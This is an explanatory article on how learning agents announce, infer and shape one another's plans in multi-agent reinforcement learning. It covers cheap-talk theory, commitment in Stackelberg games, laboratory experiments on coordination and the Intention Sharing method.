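# Intention Broadcasting and Opponent Modelling among Learning Agents

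## What does it mean for learning agents to announce or anticipate plans?

Learning agents that share an environment can anticipate one another through intention broadcasting and opponent modelling. An agent that broadcasts its intention tells the others what it plans to do before it acts. An agent that models an opponent estimates the opponent's plan from observed behaviour. "Opponent" in this field means any other agent, friendly or not. In a related approach, opponent shaping, an agent considers how another agent learns, beyond its current plan, and acts to steer that learning in a useful direction. All three methods belong mainly to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs improve by trial and error in a shared environment.

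Two warehouse robots must each fetch a crate from the far wall, which they can reach by aisle A or aisle B. Each aisle fits only one robot. If they choose different aisles, each earns one point; if they meet, neither earns anything. Robot one can radio ahead that it is taking A, and if the message is true, robot two need only take B. Without a radio, robot two can predict robot one's choice by seeing its wheels turn towards A, or by noting that it took A on eighty of its last hundred trips. Robot two may instead know that robot one gradually shifts away from any aisle where it keeps getting blocked. It can then keep driving through A, accepting some blocked trips, until robot one moves over to B. In that case, robot two is influencing robot one's choice as well as predicting it.

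### Policies, returns and naive learners

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. Its adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, are often the weights of a neural network, but for robot one a single number p will do: the probability of taking aisle A. Each action brings a reward r, and the agent's aim is to maximise the discounted return

$$R_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} \gamma^l\, r_{t+l},$$

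in which the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.96 a reward ten steps away keeps about two thirds of its value; at γ = 0.5 it keeps a thousandth.

With two agents, the expected return of the first depends on both sets of parameters, so it is a function V¹(θ¹, θ²). A gradient step moves the agent's own parameters a short way in the direction in which its expected return rises fastest:

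$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

where δ is the step size. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the paper that introduced the shaping method LOLA, call an agent that learns like this a naive learner. It improves its own return as if θ² were going to stay where it is.

If robot one takes A with probability p and robot two takes A with probability q, each robot's expected score per trip is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) points. The slope of this score in p is 1 − 2q. When robot two favours A (q = 0.8), the slope is −0.6, so robot one shifts towards B, which is the right response if robot two keeps favouring A.

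But robot two is doing the same sum. If both start at 0.8, both shift towards B at the same pace, and they keep moving in step until each is tossing a fair coin, where the slope is zero and half of all trips end in a meeting. If they jump straight to the best reply instead of taking small steps, things get worse: both leave A for B, meet there, both go back to A, and so on without end. (A small difference at the start would rescue the gradient version, since the difference grows with every step until the robots have sorted themselves into separate aisles. Naive learning can succeed here, but it depends on luck.)

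This difficulty is non-stationarity, meaning that an agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents in it are learning. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a moving learning target. *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) explains that, for any one agent, the same action in the same state begins to lead to different outcomes and rewards, which breaks the assumption behind most guarantees for single-agent learning. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct only if their policies stay fixed while the agent learns. Stored experience also becomes outdated, because it records encounters with policies that the others have since abandoned.

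Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the ways of coping with other learning agents into five categories, in order of increasing sophistication. An algorithm can ignore the problem, as the naive learner does, forget old data quickly, prepare for particular types of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or assume the opponent reasons strategically too. Their running example, a predator and its prey, rules out communication, so announcing a plan is a further option. It is unusual because the agent that causes the uncertainty does part of the work of reducing it.

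### Shared, mixed and opposed interests

Whether an agent benefits from being predictable depends on how its rewards relate to those of the other agents. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, as the two robots would if one warehouse owned both and scored them on their combined crate count. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, as it would be if robot two were replaced with a guard that takes a point from robot one whenever they meet. Games between these extremes are called mixed-motive, or general-sum. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes their rewards as neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed, so that agents have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. The robots would be in this position if rival firms owned them and aisle A were the shorter route. Both would still benefit from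 avoiding a meeting, but each would do better if the other took B.

Two small games appear in almost all experiments on opponent shaping. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, each agent chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Foerster and colleagues use the payoffs below, with the row agent's listed first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
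| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

An agent gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of −3 against a defector. Both agents therefore defect and get −2 each, although they would have got −1 each by cooperating, which makes the game a social dilemma. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone.

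Matching pennies is the standard zero-sum case. Each agent shows heads or tails. The row agent wins if the coins match, and otherwise the column agent wins.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Whichever sides the two agents show, one of them would do better by switching, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses between the two sides at random with equal probability, and each has an average payoff of zero.

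Repetition changes the first game because agents that remember earlier rounds can reward and punish each other's moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Against it, an agent that always cooperates gets −1 per round, for a discounted total of −1/(1 − γ). An agent that always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a total of −2γ/(1 − γ). Always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting once γ reaches ½, and comparing it with alternating between the two moves gives the same threshold. The threshold depends on the payoffs. With the more common values of 3, 0, 5 and 1, Garrido-Merchán finds that tit-for-tat needs a γ of ⅔. The LOLA experiments on this game set γ at 0.96, far above both thresholds.

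Mutual tit-for-tat is then an equilibrium, but so is permanent defection, and the folk theorem of game theory establishes that there are infinitely many others. Reporting that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore conveys very little. Garrido-Merchán warns that a measured rate of cooperation reflects the agents' memory and discount factor as well as their learning rule, and this warning applies to many of the results in this field. Agents with no memory can sustain only mutual defection, whatever their learning rule. Foerster and colleagues give their agents a memory of one round, so a complete policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. That is enough memory for tit-for-tat, but naive learners still mostly end up defecting.

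Two agents playing matching pennies have no reason to cooperate, because their payoffs always sum to zero. Repeating the game only gives each agent a record in which to look for patterns in the other's play.

### What counts as an intention

Authors use "intention" to mean quite different things. Taking robot one as the sender, the table orders these meanings by how much of the sender's future behaviour a receiver could work out.

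| Form | What robot one discloses | What robot two still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | It is about to turn into aisle A | Everything after this step |
| Imagined trajectory | The next ten positions it expects to occupy | What it will do if something blocks the route |
| Distribution over future positions | Probably the far end of A, less probably B | The order and timing of its moves |
| Goal | The crate it is going to fetch | The route, unless robot two can work it out |
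| Full policy | Its parameters θ | Only the results of random draws and of events still to come |

*Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) gives the basic motive for sharing intentions, which is that agents learn each other's intentions directly instead of having to infer them. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), each agent runs a learned simulation of its surroundings forward and sends its teammate a compressed version of the imagined trajectory. In *Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning* (2023), each robot samples several possible routes from its current position, fits a Gaussian distribution to them, and sends that distribution. One variant fits only the endpoints of the routes, which can produce a wide distribution, and another fits every waypoint, which often produces a narrower one. In *Learning to Share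 and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018), the intention is a goal that only one agent knows, and that agent benefits from revealing it to a collaborator and hiding it from a competitor.

The order is clear at both ends, since a trajectory contains the next action, and a full policy, together with a model of the environment, yields everything above it. The place of goals is debatable. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* rates an imagined trajectory as far more informative than a declared goal. That is surely right for the next few steps, because two robots heading for the same shelf may take different aisles. But there is a case for ranking the goal higher, because it can stay the same when the plan has to change. If a fallen box blocks aisle A, the announced trajectory is useless, but a receiver that knows the goal can work out the detour. Which of the two discloses more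 depends on how far ahead the receiver must look and how well it can predict the sender's plan from its goal.

A system can also combine rows. The driving agents in *IntNet* (2026) communicate twice in each time step. They first exchange their current observations and a "fingerprint" of their policy, which summarizes how each has recently been making decisions. They then exchange the observations they predict for themselves over a fixed number of future steps. Sharing more does not always help, however. Sharing longer routes hurt the team of path-planning robots because they replanned so often that they frequently didn't drive the routes they had announced.

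LOLA agents send no messages, but the first versions read the opponent's exact parameters, which is the fullest disclosure on the list. Foerster and colleagues designed the method to account for the opponent's next learning step. The agents also need the opponent's rewards, because the update includes the opponent's expected return. The researchers acknowledge that an adversary would normally hide its parameters, and in the same paper they offer a variant that estimates them from observed actions. Such an estimate can reproduce the opponent's behaviour without recovering its parameters, because reordering the units of a neural network changes its weights but not its choices.

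### Who gains, and at what cost

We can compare these methods by the sender's gain, the receiver's gain, the effect on third parties and the resources the channel uses. An agent's gain is its expected return with the disclosure minus its expected return in the same game without it.

The rival robots show why the effects of an announcement on sender and receiver should be measured separately. Suppose a robot alone in the short aisle A earns 2, a robot alone in B earns 1, and robots that meet earn nothing. With no communication and no convention about who gives way, each robot enters A two thirds of the time in the symmetric equilibrium and earns ⅔ on average. If robot one announces A, means it, and robot two believes it, they earn 2 and 1. The sender gains 1⅓ and the receiver only ⅓, so each robot would rather be the one that announces. In matching pennies, the sender loses and the receiver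 gains. An agent that truthfully announces heads and is believed goes from an average of 0 to a certain −1, while the receiver goes from 0 to 1.

An experiment with only two agents cannot show effects on third parties. A third robot that used to have aisle B to itself will now meet robot two there, and adding up the first two robots' gains leaves out its loss. Signalling may also use bandwidth, cause delay, or take up a time step in which the agent could have moved. When signalling has none of these drawbacks and the message binds nobody, the message is cheap talk, and whether a receiver should believe it is a separate question.

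Agents that earn more after gaining a communication channel may have learned to coordinate by other means, while the channel carries noise. Garrido-Merchán therefore recommends checking whether the messages vary with what the sender privately knows and whether the receiver acts differently when the message changes. Lowe and colleagues proposed both checks in 2019.

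## When does announcing a plan pay, and when should it be believed?

Robot one can radio "I am taking aisle A" and still turn into aisle B without penalty. Its message is cheap talk, so the words alone give robot two no reason to trust it. Robot two has to consider what robot one would gain from being believed, which depends on the payoffs. Game theorists worked out the main cases in the 1980s and 1990s, and economists have tested several of them on students playing for money.

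### Vague messages and ignored messages

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies messages about facts. A sender who knows a number sends a message about it to a receiver who doesn't, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Their interests are close, but the sender wants the receiver to act as if the number were somewhat higher. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey of the theory, gives the example of a job applicant who wants an employer to think she is a little more able than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she cannot do.

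Suppose robot one will occupy aisle A for t hours, where t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only robot one knows t. Robot two must decide how long to stay out of the aisle. Its ideal wait is t hours, while robot one's ideal is for it to wait t + b hours, where b is a safety margin of 0.1. Each robot's loss is the square of the gap between the actual wait and its ideal wait.

An exact report cannot work here. If robot two took the figures literally, robot one would add 0.1 to each of them. If robot two learned to subtract 0.1, robot one would add 0.2, and so on. But a vague report can work, such as robot one saying "short" when t is below 0.3 and "long" otherwise. Robot two then waits for the average of the times covered by the word it hears, which is 0.15 hours for "short" and 0.65 for "long". When t is exactly 0.3, robot one wants a wait of 0.4, which is equally far from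 both, so it has no preference between the words. When t is smaller it prefers "short", and when t is larger it prefers "long". Robot one tells the truth because its only possible exaggeration, saying "long" when t is below 0.3, would move the wait further from the one it wants.

The boundary between the two words lies at ½ − 2b, so it reaches zero when b is ¼, and robot one can convey nothing when b is ¼ or more. A code with three words needs a b below 1/12. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under fairly general assumptions, the sender in equilibrium in effect reports only which interval the number lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds. The intervals can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer, and the sender can report the exact number only when their interests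 coincide.

Even then, the receiver may ignore every message. If robot two ignores the radio, robot one loses nothing by sending random noise, and robot two then has no reason to listen. Neither can gain by changing only its own behaviour, so this is an equilibrium, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. The same argument shows that every cheap-talk game has one.

Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction for people who share a language. A listener starts from the usual meaning of the words, then asks why the speaker would want her to believe it. Agents that must invent their own code lack this starting point. If their first messages are random, they begin at or near the babbling equilibrium, where neither side gains much by changing first. They may still leave it, though. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, describes experiments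 in which researchers scrambled the message labels so that players had no common language. Informative messages usually emerged, but more slowly than with a common language.

### Two tests for an announced plan

A plan differs from a fact because the sender can still change it after sending the message. Farrell and Rabin therefore give the receiver two tests. A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. A message is self-committing if the receiver's belief in it gives the sender a reason to carry out the plan.

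In their example of pure coordination, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together. They get 3 each if they meet at any one of three equally good restaurants, and 1 each if they meet at a worse one at the railway station. If Susan says she is going to the second restaurant and Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want to send him there. The message therefore passes both tests, and by talking they get 3 each. If they could not talk, they might both go to the station because it is the obvious landmark, and get only 1 each.

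The message "I will cooperate" fails both tests in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs given earlier, a sender who means to defect still wants the receiver to cooperate, because that raises the sender's payoff from −2 to 0. Even if the receiver believes the promise, the sender has no reason to keep it, since defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does. For the same reason, a receiver who trusts the promise completely has no reason to cooperate.

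The announcement "I am taking A" passes both tests in the rival robots' aisle game, where a robot alone in A earns 2 and a robot alone in B earns 1. In matching pennies, an agent that announces "I will show heads" wins by showing tails if its opponent believes it, so that announcement fails both tests.

It is harder to judge an announcement in the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag, which they can only catch together, and hare, which either can catch alone. Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, used these payoffs:

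| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunters choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare. The stag equilibrium is better for both hunters, but choosing stag is risky. If a hunter expects the other to choose stag with probability q, stag yields 9q on average and hare yields 8q + 7(1 − q), so stag is better only when q is above 7/8.

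"I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag gets 9 by doing the same and 8 by hunting hare. But it is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to hunt hare also wants to be believed. He gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other hunts hare. Aumann concluded that, because a hunter would say "stag" whatever he planned, the message gives no information about what he will do, and that even an agreement to hunt stag changes nothing.

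But a hunter who expects the other to trust his message should hunt stag, since a payoff of 9 beats 8. Only a hunter who doubts that his message will work has a reason to choose hare, and he sends the message in case it does. Whether the message is credible then depends on whether people expect it to be, which the payoffs do not determine. Farrell had already suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if the sender chooses his action before his message, but much less clear if he chooses the message first. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would "do a good deal" to get both hunters to choose stag.

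### What people do with announcements

In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested a game in which two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing it, as in the aisle game. They compared play without messages, play in which one player announced an intended action, and play in which both players announced simultaneously, either once or in three successive rounds.

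Three years later, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (*Communication in Coordination Games*) ran a stag hunt in which a player who chose hare always got 800, two who chose stag got 1,000 each, and a lone stag hunter got nothing. A player who intends to choose hare in this game doesn't care what the other does, so the temptation that Aumann described is missing. Clark, Kay and Sefton (*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, 1997) restored that temptation in a second version, where hare earned 700 against hare and 900 against stag. Their 160 participants in Manchester played one version or the other. In the sessions with messages, both players announced a choice by computer at the same time.

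In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) studied one-way messages with 252 people in Barcelona. The sender marked A or B on a slip of paper that read "I intend to play", and the experimenters carried it to the receiver. One version of the game used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. In both the Manchester and Barcelona studies, participants played ten anonymous rounds and changed partners between rounds, so they had little chance to build a reputation.

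The table gives the share of games in which the players coordinated. In a stag hunt, this means both chose stag. The figures for the two studies by Cooper and colleagues come from Crawford's survey.

| Game | Study | No messages | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | Cooper and colleagues | 41% | 95% | 55% |
| Stag hunt, hare always pays the same | Cooper and colleagues | about 0% | 53% | 90% |
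| Stag hunt, hare always pays the same | Clark and colleagues | 2% | not run | 70% |
| Stag hunt with Aumann's temptation | Clark and colleagues | 5.5% | not run | 18.5% |
| Stag hunt with Aumann's payoffs × 10 | Charness | 17% | 86% | not run |

#### One voice or two

In the battle of the sexes, one-way messages did far better than two-way messages because they broke the symmetry between the players. Each player wants the other to give way, and a single announcement settles which one does, almost always in the sender's favour. When both announce at once, each is likely to name the option it prefers, so the announcements cancel out. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping aside in the same direction.

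Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, modelled this problem for firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. His firms follow their announcements when these fit together and otherwise play as if nobody had spoken. The rival robots can use the same rule. Without messages they earn ⅔ each on average and end up in different aisles 44% of the time. With one round of simultaneous announcements, a robot that says "A" gets 2 if the other says "B", and falls back to ⅔ if the other also says "A". A robot that says "B" gets 1 if the other says "A", and otherwise ⅔. If the other robot says "A" with probability a, the two options are equally good when

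$$2(1-a) + \tfrac{2}{3}a = a + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-a),$$

which gives a = 4/5. Each robot then earns 14/15 on average, and they take different aisles 62% of the time.

A second round raises each robot's average only slightly, to about 0.996, and further rounds bring it closer to 1 without passing it. At that limit the robots still meet, or leave the better aisle empty, in a third of all trips. If they always chose different aisles and took turns in A, they would average 1½. Farrell proved more generally that cheap talk cannot achieve complete coordination in such games if there is even a small conflict of interest. In the experiment, three rounds of two-way messages raised coordination from 55% to 63%, and Crawford judges the results very close to Farrell's predictions.

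Letting only one side announce its plan avoids the problem, and some cooperative teams use leader-follower protocols based on the same idea. But the players must first agree on which side will announce, and if their interests really conflict, they may fight over that instead.

A stag hunt doesn't have this difficulty, because both hunters prefer the same outcome and do the same thing to reach it. They hesitate because each fears that the other will play safe. A one-way message reassures the receiver, but the sender must still guess whether the receiver trusts it enough to risk choosing stag. When both announce "stag", each has heard the other's intention. In the stag hunt where hare always gives the same payoff, Clark and colleagues found that 92% of choices fitted the rule of choosing stag if both players announced it and hare otherwise.

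#### Did people keep their word?

Participants in the Manchester experiment announced stag about equally often in both versions of the game, but Aumann's temptation made them much less likely to keep their word. When hare always paid the same, both players followed through on 137 of 148 agreements to choose stag. When a hare player earned more if the other chose stag, both followed through on only 32 of 130. The other agreements ended in announcement mismatches, in which at least one player's final action differed from the announced one. In this second version, messages also raised the share of games in which one player chose stag and the other hare, from 27% to 47%.

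Charness found almost the opposite. With Aumann's payoffs, senders announced stag in 89 of 90 games, and both players chose stag in 77 of them. Charness also ran the tempting Manchester game with his own one-way procedure and got joint stag 84% of the time, so the payoffs cannot explain the disagreement between the two studies. The number of senders, the paper slips and the participants remain possible explanations, and the data do not separate them.

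The 7/8 threshold, which applies to both games, could explain such a gap. Charness's senders kept their word in 79 of the 89 games in which they announced stag (89%), just enough for a receiver to gain by trusting them. In Manchester, players chose stag only half the time after both had announced it, so hare was the better reply. People in each place responded sensibly to those around them. In a game like this, whether to believe an announcement depends partly on the population it comes from, and a small drop in honesty can make believing it a mistake.

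Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. In another treatment, senders had to record their action before writing the message, and receivers knew this. The payoffs differed slightly from Aumann's, with 10 points instead of 0 for a lone stag hunter. Both players hunted stag in 88% of games when the message came first, 38% when the action came first and 13% without messages. When the action came first, only 57% of senders who announced stag had chosen it, and 56% of the receivers who got that message trusted it. Receivers needed to be about 86% sure that the sender had chosen stag for stag to be worth the risk, so those who trusted the message earned less on average than they would have by hunting hare.

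Groups varied widely around these averages. Of the six groups that chose actions first, two hunted stag almost throughout, two quickly settled on hare and two remained mixed. Charness's most cautious statistical test, which counts each group as one observation, found no significant difference between this treatment and having no messages. Standard game theory predicts no effect of timing, because the receiver sees neither the action nor the sender's reasoning in either order. *Timing of messages and the Aumann conjecture* later offered an explanation that treats the sender as two selves, one that acts and one that signals.

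Charness used a prisoner's dilemma to test whether people in Barcelona had kept their word because they disliked breaking a written promise. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 games and kept the promise in 7 of them. Receivers were not fooled, and cooperated about as rarely as the senders did. This fits the theory well, because the same kind of written note was almost useless once the message was no longer self-committing.

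Credible messages do not guarantee a good outcome, either. Clark and colleagues added a third stag hunt in which joint hare paid 900 points each, joint stag paid 1,000 each, and a hare player preferred the other to choose hare as well, so both messages were now self-signalling. But fewer than half the announcements named stag, and players mostly used the channel to settle on hare, apparently because they had only 100 points to gain from stag. Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, model players who reason only a few steps ahead and also find mixed results. In symmetric two-by-two games, one-way messages never reduce coordination but sometimes lower average payoffs, and adding a second sender helps in some games and hurts in others.

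All these results come from people, who bring a language and habits of honesty to the laboratory. Language models also bring a language. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that non-binding messages reduced how often four small models switched actions between rounds, from 64% of cases to 19%.

### What commitment adds

A commitment is an announced action or policy that the sender cannot, or will not, change afterwards. Receivers therefore don't have to judge whether the sender will follow through, and the sender can benefit from announcing plans that nobody would believe as cheap talk.

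The standard model is the Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and makes its best reply. The leader takes that reply into account. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, define the problem in terms of costs. In terms of returns, the leader chooses its action x₁ to solve

$$\max_{x_1} V^1\big(x_1, x_2^*(x_1)\big), \qquad x_2^*(x_1) \in \arg\max_{x_2} V^2(x_1, x_2),$$

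where x₂* is the follower's best reply. Suppose two firms make the same product. The leader can choose a large or a standard output, and the follower a small or a standard one. The leader's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Small | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Standard** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader prefers standard output whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is also standard output, and each earns 4. If the leader can build a large plant first and let the follower see it, the follower's best reply is small output, and the leader earns 5. Announcing large output without building the plant would not work, because if the follower believed the announcement and chose small output, the leader would switch to standard output and earn 6. The announcement is therefore not self-committing.

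Here the leader gains, but the follower's profit drops from 4 to 2 and their joint profit drops from 8 to 7. In the aisle game, by contrast, robot one's announcement raised both robots' earnings, so a leader's commitment can help or hurt the follower. A leader that can choose whether to commit never loses by having the option, though in some games, such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it gains nothing. Fiez and colleagues also found an advantage for the leader when they simulated learning agents in a duopoly and in a game about choosing locations.

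#### Committing to a random choice

Revealing an action first can hurt. In matching pennies, for example, showing heads in advance turns an average payoff of 0 into a certain −1. But an agent that commits to choosing heads with probability p gets −|2p − 1| on average against the best reply. It loses an average of 0.2 at 60/40 and nothing at 50/50, even if the opponent has read its whole program. The opponent must not see the result of the coin toss before replying, since that would reveal the action.

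*Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets* (Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, 2010) proved a general version of this. In a two-player game, a leader that can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, leaving aside special cases in which the follower's payoffs tie. Intuitively, the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have used in its best equilibrium, and may find something better.

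In the duopoly, the leader can do better by committing to large output with a probability just above one half and to standard output otherwise. At exactly one half, the follower would expect 2½ from either choice, so just above it the follower prefers small output. The leader then earns 5 about half the time and 6 the other half, for an average of almost 5½, compared with 5 from committing to large output for certain. The follower also does better, with about 2½ instead of 2. However, this commitment is hard to prove. A follower can inspect a plant, but it cannot tell from one observed decision whether the leader really chose at random. The leader would have to reveal its decision rule or build up a long record.

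#### Does a little noise ruin it?

Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that the leader's advantage disappears if the follower's view of the leader's action is even slightly unreliable. Suppose the follower misreads the leader's output 1% of the time, and that in equilibrium the leader is certain to choose large. The follower knows this, so if it sees standard output, it concludes that it has misread the signal and chooses small anyway. The leader can therefore switch to standard output without affecting the follower's reply, and earn 6. So this cannot be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomizes is the one in which both choose standard, as if the leader had not moved first.

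Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. Suppose the leader chooses large output 99% of the time and standard output 1%. When the follower sees standard output, it is equally likely that the leader chose large and the follower misread it, or that the leader chose standard and the follower read it correctly. The follower is therefore indifferent between its two replies and can choose small about 49% of the time. When it sees large output, it always chooses small. The leader then earns about 4.99 from either output, so it has no reason to change its mix. As the noise shrinks, the leader's profit approaches the 5 it would get with perfect observation.

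The equilibrium in which both firms choose standard output still exists, so van Damme and Hurkens also needed an argument for selecting the one that preserves the leader's advantage. Their reply preserves the value of commitment in theory, but the equilibrium they select is hard for agents to learn by trial and error. The leader has to keep choosing standard output at the right rate although it gains nothing by doing so, and the follower has to randomize at the right rate too. In practice, Bagwell's objection is easier to avoid when the follower can check the commitment itself, for example by reading a contract or a program, instead of inferring it from one noisy observation.

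### When outsiders pay for the agreement

The sender and receiver may both gain from an announcement that harms someone else. Farrell and Rabin consider a firm that tells its competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each firm will punish a breach by returning to full output, and neither discounts future profits too heavily, keeping the agreement is an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. It is usually not self-signalling, since a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut back. The game has the same structure as Aumann's stag hunt, except that the firms gain because customers pay higher prices. Farrell and Rabin think such talk can do harm even though its credibility is weak, and they note that antitrust law reflects the same view.

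The Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which US airlines owned jointly, collected their fares and distributed them to reservation systems by computer. In December 1992 the US Department of Justice sued the company and eight large airlines, alleging that they had used the system to negotiate fare increases. An airline could file a higher fare with a first ticket date some weeks ahead, so that nobody could yet buy a ticket at that price, and then watch how its rivals responded. The higher fare could take effect if they filed matching increases; otherwise the airline could postpone or withdraw it without having lost any passengers.

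The government also alleged that airlines used codes attached to the fares to link routes. A carrier could thus signal that it would end a discount on a route important to a rival if the rival ended one on a route important to the carrier. The airlines settled without a trial, and by 1994 they had accepted court orders that restricted advance announcements of this kind.

Filing a future fare cost almost nothing and did not commit an airline to charging it, so the announcements were close to cheap talk. They could still work because the airlines competed on the same routes every day and could quickly see whether a rival had followed through. If the government's account was right, senders and receivers both gained from better coordination, while passengers paid higher fares.

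## How do cooperating agents broadcast their plans, and what does the team gain?

Agents that share one reward have no motive to lie to each other, because misleading a teammate lowers the liar's own score. If one warehouse owns both robots and counts their crates together, robot two can assume that robot one's radio message is honest. The harder problems are deciding what robot one should send and finding out whether robot two uses it.

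Broadcasting a plan can help a team a lot with very little data. If two robots each choose aisle A or B by tossing a coin, half the time they meet in the same aisle and bring back nothing. The other half they bring back two crates, so they average one crate per trip. If one robot first sends a single bit naming its aisle, the other can take the other aisle, and they bring back two crates every trip. But a fixed rule that robot one always takes A and robot two always takes B would work just as well without a radio. A message improves on a good convention only when the best plan depends on something the receiver doesn't know, such as which crate robot one has to fetch that day.

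### Intention Sharing, step by step

*Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Sung, 2021) introduced a method called Intention Sharing. Agents in earlier systems had learned to send messages about what they had seen so far. Intention Sharing was designed to let agents tell each other what they planned to do next, as a car's indicator does for other drivers.

At each time step t, an agent has its own observation o and the messages that all agents sent one step earlier. It uses these to choose its action, then builds its next message as follows.

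1. A neural network, the action predictor, guesses what each teammate is about to do.
2. Another network, the observation predictor, takes the agent's observation, its own action and the guessed actions, and estimates how the observation will change. Adding this change to the current observation gives the predicted next one:
$$\hat o_{t+1} = o_t + f_o(o_t, a_t, \hat a_t^{\text{others}}).$$
3. The agent feeds the predicted observation into its own policy to find out what it would do then. It repeats the cycle until it has a trajectory of H steps. In the main experiments H was 5, which means the real current step and four imagined ones.
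4. An attention mechanism gives each step a weight and adds the steps up into one short list of numbers, which is the message.

If τₕ stands for the observation and action at step h of the trajectory, the message is

$$m_t = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_h\, W_V \tau_h, \qquad \alpha_h \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q m_{t-1})\cdot(W_K \tau_h)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The matrix W_V shrinks each step to the size of a message. The weights α add up to 1, and each step's weight depends on how well that step matches the messages the agent has just received (d is the length of the vectors being compared). For example, if robot two's last message was about aisle A, robot one could learn to give most weight to the step when it expects to enter that aisle.

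Training adjusts the two predictors by comparing their predictions with what happened. It adjusts the attention matrices using the teammates' returns. The software calculates how a small change in the message would alter each agent's action and expected return, then changes the sender's matrices to increase those returns. The agents therefore learn to send whatever mixture of present and future information helps the team, using a code they develop during training. Training requires access to every agent's observations and actions, but afterwards the agents exchange only the messages.

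The forecast is limited by the simplifying assumption that teammates will keep sending the same messages throughout the agent's imagined trajectory. Kim and colleagues also tried predicting future messages, but this caused larger errors.

### What Intention Sharing achieved in 2021

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In predator-prey, two to four agents try to capture nine stationary prey, and each capture rewards the whole team. Teams of two or three start from a single point and must spread out. In teams of four, two agents must reach a prey together to capture it, so the team has to split into pairs. In cooperative navigation, each of three agents must reach its own landmark without hitting the others. In traffic junction, three or four vehicles cross an intersection. Each vehicle knows where all the others are but not whether they will turn or go straight.

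Kim and colleagues compared Intention Sharing with MADDPG, a standard learning method without messages, and with three systems whose agents learn to send messages about the past and present (DIAL, TarMAC and ATOC). They built all four messaging systems on MADDPG and made their messages the same size, so Intention Sharing's advantage did not come from larger messages. It earned the highest returns in every task, averaged over ten training runs. The difference was clearest with four predators, where the three older systems did no better than MADDPG. The paper reports the results as learning curves without a table, so the size of the gains is hard to state precisely.

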